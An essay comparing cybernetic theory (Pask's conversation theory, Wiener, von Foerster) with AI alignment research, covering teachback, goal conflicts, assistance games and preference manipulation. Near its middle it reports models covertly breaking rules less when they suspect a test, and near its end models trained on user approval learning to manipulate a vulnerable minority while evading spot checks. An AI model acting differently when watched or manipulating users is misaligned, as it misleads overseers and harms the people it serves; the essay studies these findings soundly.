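*Towards Fourth-Order Cybernetics in AI Governance*, by Jiříčková, cites von Foerster but is about how small firms manage the risks of AI. A "fourth-order" system can redefine itself within its surroundings. For example, a firm would revise what it counts as a high risk after hearing from staff and customers. Jiříčková illustrates this with imagined firms in consulting, education and finance. However, a firm that includes itself in what it reviews already fits von Foerster's second order.

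Pangaro's plan is the most ambitious. In a 2021 talk, he complained that people could not learn why Google's ranking gave them particular results, could not question or redirect YouTube's next suggestion, and could decline but not define what Facebook showed them. He wanted novelty, choice, transparency and conversation to become the core principles of AI.

He planned to collect good examples of interactive systems, describe where AI is already influential, match those settings with better forms of interaction, and then publish prototypes for others to criticise. He also wanted to revive the Macy conferences with participants from more countries, disciplines and generations. He quoted Larry Richards's suggestion that an AI system might help people converse with one another, and might then learn from the ideas they produced.

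Pangaro spoke fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Users can now question a chatbot's suggestions and ask for different ones, which addresses some of his complaints. They still cannot see all the purposes of the company that runs it. The plan also lacks a measure of success, so it is hard to tell whether a conversational system would serve people better or only hold their attention longer.

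### Is the likeness only hindsight?

A sceptic can say that the comparison was bound to succeed, because Pask and von Foerster wrote a great deal, the review has dozens of categories, and anyone who knows both can find matching pairs. A handbook for married couples would also match most of the table, since it would advise readers to notice their own part in a quarrel, consider the other person's view, say what they are thinking, try new things together and leave each other some freedom. Those matches would not show that marriage guidance anticipated AI alignment, and the sceptic can say the same of cybernetics.

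The sceptic is largely right about most of the six ideas. The cyberneticians stated them earlier and sometimes more precisely, but a researcher who had never heard of their work would lose little. The best reply to the sceptic concerns the idea with the weakest modern counterpart. Shen and colleagues call for mutual understanding, and Pask had already devised a procedure for testing it.

Suppose Joan uses an AI system to decide the order of her repair calls and tells it to put urgent ones first. The system explains her instruction back to her, saying that homes without heating come first because cold can be dangerous. She then gives it a new case in which, on a warm day, a healthy young man has no heating and a nursing home has no hot water. If the system puts the young man first, it has learned the rule about heating but not the reason for it.

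Then they swap roles. Joan says the system put a certain house last because it is far away. She copies the record, changes the address to a nearby one and runs the system again. If the house still comes last, her explanation is wrong or incomplete. On a day of ordinary calls, high satisfaction and good team performance could have hidden both mistakes.

Pask was not alone in asking for an explanation back; nurses, for example, often ask patients to repeat instructions in their own words. He added the requirement that both sides be able to give a derivation. Researchers would still have to find out whether the test predicts fewer mistakes at work and whether people will tolerate it, since many of LearnLM's pupils disliked explaining themselves. The test would show whether Joan and the system mean the same thing by "urgent", but not what to do if the company that runs the system wanted the most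 profitable calls first.

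## Agreement on meaning and agreement on goals

Conversation theory offers little help with a conflict like the one between Joan and the company, mainly because Pask fixed the participants' goals before they started.

### Purpose for and purpose in

In *The Meaning of Cybernetics in the Behavioural Sciences* (1969), Pask set out to extend the word "goal" beyond devices like the thermostat and the torpedo, whose targets an engineer had fixed. He distinguished the purpose in a system, meaning its own goal, from an observer's purpose for it.

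In a museum, the purpose in the thermostat may be to keep its sensor at 20 degrees. The curator's purpose for the thermostat is to stop the paintings from cracking, and the finance director's is to keep the heating bill down. Each observer of a system can have a different purpose for it. A system can also achieve the purpose in it without achieving any purpose for it. If the sensor hangs beside a radiator, the thermostat will keep it at 20 degrees while the paintings freeze.

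Pask then divided systems by how an observer learns their goals. A taciturn system cannot discuss its goals, so the observer has to assert one, or discover one by watching, and then treats it as the purpose for the system. Jennings did this with *Stentor* when he concluded that the animal was trying to escape the dye. A language-oriented system can accept a goal from anyone who speaks its language, and can describe its own goals in the same language. A woman sitting silently on a train is language-oriented, because another passenger could ask where she is going.

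A language model seems to qualify too, since a user can give it a goal in a sentence and ask what it is trying to do. But what a system says about its goal is only evidence of the goal. The woman on the train might say she is visiting her mother when she is going to a job interview. An observer who doubts a system's account of itself can watch its behavior instead, as if it were taciturn. With current models this check is less reliable than it sounds. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that models covertly broke rules less often when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test.

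Pask also recognised that people often pursue goals they have not fully specified. In an essay on architecture from the same year, he wrote that design goals are nearly always like this. Suppose a customer tells Joan that she wants her house to be comfortable. This doesn't specify how warm the bedrooms should be or how much she is willing to spend. When Joan asks, the customer realises that she mostly wants a warm bathroom at six in the morning. The two of them worked out this goal by talking, rather than uncovering one the customer already had.

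This is the most favourable case for conversation theory, because the conversation does produce agreement on a goal. But one side can also easily steer the other. If Joan earns a commission on underfloor heating and mentions it first, the customer may end up wanting it.

### The experimental contract

A psychologist can make a rat want food by keeping it hungry. With a person, she can ask him to adopt a goal for half an hour, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Pask called this arrangement the experimental contract and relied on it in his own research. It works only with language-oriented systems.

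Before the strict conversation began, the learner had agreed in the contract to try to understand a particular subject and, under the cooperative externalisation technique, to show her reasoning as she did so. In CASTE she picked her own aim, so in a limited sense the conversation did concern her goals. But she could choose only among aims that the system supported equally, and it had no provision for a student who, for example, wanted to learn just enough probability to win at poker.

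Pask's experiments therefore could not have shown whether conversation settles conflicts over goals. Suppose he had invited 100 people, 20 had refused the contract, and the other 80 had all reached an understanding. The success rate would be 100 percent, but we would learn nothing from it about the 20 who refused.

This was a sensible way to run an experiment. Almost every laboratory study depends on people agreeing to do what the experimenter asks, and Pask was unusually open about it. The contract also let him study how people form concepts without worrying much about whether they wanted to.

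The difficulty arises when people use the procedure in a setting where nobody has made the contract, such as the classrooms in the LearnLM trial. A person who signs up for a chatbot accepts terms of service, but these seldom describe the goal towards which the company trains the model.

### A buyer and a seller

Joan wants to buy a used van from Alan. She can pay up to £8,000, from £3,000 in savings and a £5,000 bank loan. Alan will not take less than £8,500, because he owes that much on the van and must clear the debt before selling.

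Joan and Alan each teach back the other's case. Joan correctly says that if the lender wrote off £1,000 of the debt, Alan would accept £7,500. Alan correctly says that if Joan had another £1,000 in savings, she would pay up to £9,000. Each can derive the other's price and apply the derivation to a new case, so by Pask's standard they understand each other. They still have no price that both can accept, and further explanation will not help, because neither has misunderstood anything.

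Now suppose Alan owes only £6,000, and that this is the least he will take. Any price between £6,000 and £8,000 leaves both of them better off than no sale, but every pound Joan saves is a pound Alan loses. The teachbacks do not settle the price, and they may help one side against the other. If Alan knows that Joan can pay £8,000 and she knows nothing about his debt, he can hold out for the full £8,000.

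Opponents also want to understand each other, though not for each other's benefit. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives the example of Admiral Nelson, who took risks at sea because he had judged from past battles how inexperienced the continental navies were. Napoleon likewise exploited the rigid thinking of the Austrian general Wurmser. Wiener's point was that good players study their actual opponent's record instead of preparing for a perfect opponent.

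Understanding can still remove conflicts that are only apparent. In the earlier case where Alan owes £8,500, Joan might ask about the rest of his plans and learn that he is about to pay somebody £900 to fit a boiler. She could fit it in two days and pay him £8,000 for the van, and he could put £500 of what he saves towards his debt. They had looked stuck because they were talking only about the price.

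Teachback is therefore worth doing before anyone decides that two goals conflict. If Joan and Alan understand each other thoroughly and still cannot find a trade like the boiler, they have good reason to think the conflict is real.

### Where two targets meet

Joan and Alan knew what they wanted and kept to it, but people and machines that interact for months may change their targets. In this simple model, a listener wants no advertising on a music service, and the program that schedules the adverts has a target of 10 minutes an hour. At each step the listener closes 0.3 of the gap between them and the program closes 0.1. If h is the listener's target and m is the program's:

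new h = h + 0.3 × (m − h)
new m = m − 0.1 × (m − h)

| Step | Listener's target | Program's target | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 9.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 4.80 | 8.40 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 5.88 | 8.04 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 6.92 | 7.69 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 7.37 | 7.54 | 0.17 |

Each step leaves 0.6 of the previous gap, so the gap shrinks towards zero. The listener covers 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1), or three-quarters, of the original distance to the program's target, so the two meet at 7.5 minutes.

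By then they fully agree. If the service surveys the listener, she will truthfully answer that the amount of advertising is about right. But they would also have met at 7.5 if the listener had started at 10 and the program at 0, with the listener closing 0.1 of the gap and the program 0.3. In that case the program would have moved more than the listener. Somebody who sees only the final 7.5 cannot tell which of them moved more, just as von Foerster could not tell from a stable result which operation had produced it.

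The warehouse manager and the forecasting program also settled on a middle value, 8 days, but anyone could check their estimate against the next delivery. There is no similar check for what a person wants. Her starting target of zero is one possible standard, though she may have had a good reason to leave it. The numbers in the table would be the same whether she learned that the adverts pay the musicians or just got used to them.

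Evaluating the agreement requires a record of both targets from the beginning and an account of why each side moved. Pask's methods can help with the second. If the listener can explain how she got from 0 to 7.5, and would give the same reasons to a friend who still hates adverts, her change of mind looks more like a decision than a habit.

### Power, speed and lies

The model does not explain why the listener moves three times as fast as the program. Often one side moves faster because it has more to lose if they fail to agree. In the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the outcome of a negotiation depends on what each party would get without a deal. In simple cases where only money is at stake, his solution splits the gain evenly. If Joan will pay at most £8,000 and Alan will accept no less than £6,000, the price is £7,000. If another seller then offers Joan an identical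 van for £7,000, she will pay Alan no more than that, and the price falls to £6,500. Neither has changed what they mean by "van" or "price", and no derivation has changed.

Conversation theory gives both participants the same structure, so it cannot represent the difference between someone who has an alternative, such as another van to go to, and someone who does not. Companies have a further advantage over users because they can reset a program's rate of movement from 0.1 to 0 overnight. Nash's paper appeared a quarter of a century before Pask's main statement of conversation theory, so the tools for describing unequal bargaining already existed.

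Speed was one of Wiener's main worries. He pointed out that the power to stop a machine is useless to someone who learns too late that she should use it. He compared her to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work well but who cannot stand because the muscles send back no information about their position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day that nobody buys, a six-month delay leaves him with about 1.8 million of them. Weekly stock figures would have limited the surplus to 70,000.

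In a strict conversation, the participants take turns explaining. A program that makes thousands of decisions between two of a person's remarks is not taking turns with her. Wiener thought that trouble arises whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, whichever is faster.

Lying is easy to add to the advertising model, and the side that moves less can get its way with a smaller lie. The two sides meet at a weighted average of their starting targets, with a quarter of the weight on the listener's and three-quarters on the program's. If the program's real target is 10 minutes of advertising an hour but its operators have it open at 13⅓, the two will meet at exactly 10. For the listener to reach her own target of zero by lying, she would have to claim a target of minus 30 minutes.

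Pask's notation can represent a deception. Alan has a view of the van, A(P), and he can mislead Joan about it, so that her idea of his view, J(A(P)), no longer matches A(P). But Pask had no test for catching him. A teachback exposes someone who does not know how his claim is derived, but not someone who knows the derivation and does not believe the claim, as may be true of a barrister presenting a weak case.

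### Leaving, and what happens if nobody gives way

Dubberly and Pangaro, later interpreters of Pask, write in *What is conversation?* that either side may end a conversation at any time and for any reason. To continue, each must see enough value to offset the "bio-cost", their term for the energy, time, attention and stress that the conversation takes.

This important safeguard can help even a person who never uses it. Alan lowered his price because of the second van, although Joan didn't buy it. The economist Albert Hirschman similarly argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that a complaint carries more weight if the person complaining could leave.

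But the bio-cost covers only the burden of staying, and leaving can be a burden too. A trainee who disliked SAKI could not walk away from it without risking her job. Someone who has kept two years of notes and plans in a chatbot can close the window, but will lose much of what made it useful. The freedom to leave protects these people less than it protects a passer-by who stops to look at the Colloquy of Mobiles.

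If nobody leaves and nobody gives way, the two sides need a rule for deadlock. Ashby's veto is not enough, because it stops a system from settling in a bad state but doesn't guarantee that it will reach a good one. When a person and a program steering the same robot arm disagree, the arm can stop, follow the person or follow the program. Stopping favours whichever side wanted the arm to stay where it was, so it isn't neutral. Likewise, if the adverts stay at 10 minutes until both sides agree to a change, a program with a target of 10 never has to compromise.

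### What Pask's side can reply

Pask gave the Colloquy a majority circuit to settle disputes that the mobiles' signals could not, though the circuit suited only rivals that could take turns.

Pask had also written about competition long before conversation theory. In *A Predictive Model for Self-Organizing Systems*, published in two parts in 1960 and 1961, he and von Foerster used ideas from game theory to describe competing players who may do better by forming a coalition. Players need much less than a shared understanding to form a coalition. Two shops, for example, can share the cost of a delivery van without either knowing how the other makes its money. In conversation theory, Pask described in great detail how participants share concepts but said little about what each stands to gain. A theory that could handle Joan and Alan would need to cover both the sharing of concepts and the gains,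 and Pask did not combine them.

Pask's later interactions of actors theory allows participants to agree to disagree, and Dubberly and Pangaro ask designers to check whether their products allow it too. The button that let GRE students record a disagreement with the tutor and carry on is a simple example. The student and the tutor could keep different answers because, unlike the sale of a van, the exercise didn't require them to settle on a single result.

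Dubberly and Pangaro also give the best answer to the criticism that conversation theory takes goals for granted. They distinguish coordination, where the goals are fairly clear, from collaboration, where people have to negotiate them. In their example of coordination, one person will pick up the laundry if the other buys the groceries. Their example of collaboration is two people who want to eat together, but one prefers Italian food and the other does not want to spend too much or listen to opera.

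Their flowchart for collaboration begins with a conversation to agree on a goal, followed by one to agree on an action. After acting, the participants ask whether they completed the action and whether it achieved the goal. If it did not, they try other actions, and once they run out of reasonable ones, they revise the goal. Pask's strict conversation has no such step, because the contract has already fixed the goal.

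This works well for the diners, who both want to have dinner together and can look for a cheap Italian restaurant with no music. It is less useful to people without such a shared aim, because every later stage of the flowchart depends on an initial agreement and there is no branch for a pair who never reach one. Dubberly and Pangaro accept that conversations can end badly, noting that exchanges between nations may lead to trade or war.

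They also go too far when they claim that people can agree on goals and actions only through effective conversation. A shopper who buys a loaf of bread marked £2 has agreed with the baker on an action without discussing anything. Her ability to go to another shop does more to keep the price fair than a conversation would.

### The purpose put into the machine

Wiener had already described the problem of instructing a machine in terms close to Pask's. He warned of disastrous results when two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" are coupled to achieve a common purpose but communicate incompletely about that purpose. His advice to be sure of the purpose one puts into a machine applies especially to machines that act too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene.

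He illustrated this with the story of the monkey's paw, a talisman that grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 in consolation. A teachback would have helped, because the father would have corrected his wish if he had heard it explained as £200 from any source at any cost.

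Wiener's warning about war shows why the correction can be harder in practice. A machine that learns to fight cannot train on real nuclear wars, so its makers have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what a country wants, the machine may win on points and destroy the country. The rules may also look right to everyone because nobody has thought of the situation in which they fail. *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, a LessWrong post, highlights this passage for its strong overlap with current discussions of AI risk.

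The warning covers only part of the problem. Wiener wrote about the purpose that "we" really desire, as though everyone involved shared one purpose. But the bottle factory's owner and its neighbors may want different things from it, and so may Joan and the company that runs her system.

Wiener came closer to describing a conflict between person and machine when he compared machines with slaves. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought that no slave could be completely both. He imagined a clever Greek philosopher who was enslaved by a less intelligent Roman and ended up directing his master's actions. As evidence that machines were heading the same way, he reported that after 10 to 20 hours of learning, draughts-playing programs could beat the people who had programmed them.

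The programs do not support the comparison very well. Their makers could not predict their moves, but the programs were trying to win at draughts, as their makers wanted, whereas the Greek had a life and wishes of his own. A machine that is more skilful than its owner need not have a different goal, and even a machine with no skill can have one, like the heater in a room with a cooler. However, a person who cannot follow a machine's moves will take longer to notice if its goal differs from hers.

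### Assistance games

Computer scientists have since built mathematical models in which the machine has to learn the goal itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced what researchers now call assistance games. A person and a robot play a game with a shared payoff that depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to infer it from her actions.

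This gives both of them a reason to communicate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the person may do better by teaching than by performing the task well. A cook showing a robot how she likes her kitchen might open a cupboard she doesn't need so that the robot learns what belongs there. Of the formal models, this comes closest to Pask's idea that a participant should make her thinking visible.

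The same group's *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows why a robot that is unsure of its goal has reason to let people overrule it. Suppose a program is about to book a holiday for its user. It estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth 60 to her or, if she has to cancel it, −40.

- If the program books at once, the average value is 10.
- If it does nothing, the value is 0.
- If it asks first, and she approves the booking only when she wants it, the average value is half of 60, or 30.

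The advantage of asking depends on the program's uncertainty. If the program were sure that the booking was worth 10, asking would add nothing. The advantage also depends on the user's judgement. If she decides wrongly in a fifth of cases, whatever the booking's true value, asking is worth 20, but if she decides wrongly in two fifths, it is worth 10, the same as booking at once. Wiener's concern about speed also applies, because she has to answer before the price changes.

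For years researchers could solve only small examples of these games. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant that helped people construct buildings in the video game Minecraft, although it didn't have the plans. Participants needed fewer actions to finish with the assistant than without it.

Assistance games account for goals better than conversation theory does, but they do not describe a conflict of goals. The robot has no payoff of its own, so it can be wrong about what the person wants but cannot have a different goal. The game contains something very like Pask's experimental contract, except that the machine accepts the goal instead of the person. The mathematics assumes this acceptance, so it cannot establish whether a real machine has accepted the goal.

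Conflict returns as soon as the robot has to serve more than one person. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) points out that voting theorems then apply, and that people may gain by misrepresenting what they want. If Joan's system added up how much she and the company cared about each call, both would have a reason to exaggerate. Fickinger and colleagues studied how this is discouraged when people reveal their preferences through choices that require them to give something up, because they must then also give something up to send a false signal.

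### Preferences that a machine can change

The first assistance games also assumed that the person's goals stay the same. But the listener's goals change in the advertising model, and so do the goals of people who use real systems every day.

Suppose a video service can keep recommending cookery programmes, which a viewer likes, or steer her towards other programmes. In January she would rate these 2 out of 10, but after months of watching them she would rate them 9.

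| What the service recommends | Her rating by January's preferences | Her rating by June's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Cookery all along | 6 | 6 |
| The other programmes | 2 | 9 |

The service should stay with cookery according to the viewer's January preferences, but should have changed her according to her June preferences. The ratings in the table would be the same whether the other programmes were operas or angry videos about immigrants, yet most people would welcome the first change and object to the second. Dubberly and Pangaro call a conversation effective if the changes it brings have lasting value to the participants, which leaves open whether the viewer should judge that value by her January or June standards. Von Foerster's ethical imperative is a reason to keep both kinds of programme available to her, but she could still have every choice she had in January and no longer want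 to use it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) puts this problem into mathematical form. Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods treat preferences as fixed, which can lead a system to influence people in ways they would not want. They compared eight definitions of alignment with a person whose preferences the AI can change. Each definition either allowed influence that seems clearly undesirable or was so cautious that it also ruled out useful help. They suggest that there may be no simple solution.

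An earlier paper by Carroll and others, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), offers a partial answer. It proposes comparing how a person's preferences change under a recommendation system with how they would have changed under a more trustworthy way of choosing what she sees, and penalising the system for the difference. In the example, the service would not be penalised if the viewer would have discovered opera anyway. Somebody still has to decide which comparison is trustworthy, and nobody can observe what the viewer would have come to like without the service. Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose preferences they could see.

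A training method can also produce such influence when nobody has chosen a target for it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulative replies. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a check of a few dozen random conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment does not show how many real people would respond like the vulnerable 2 percent.
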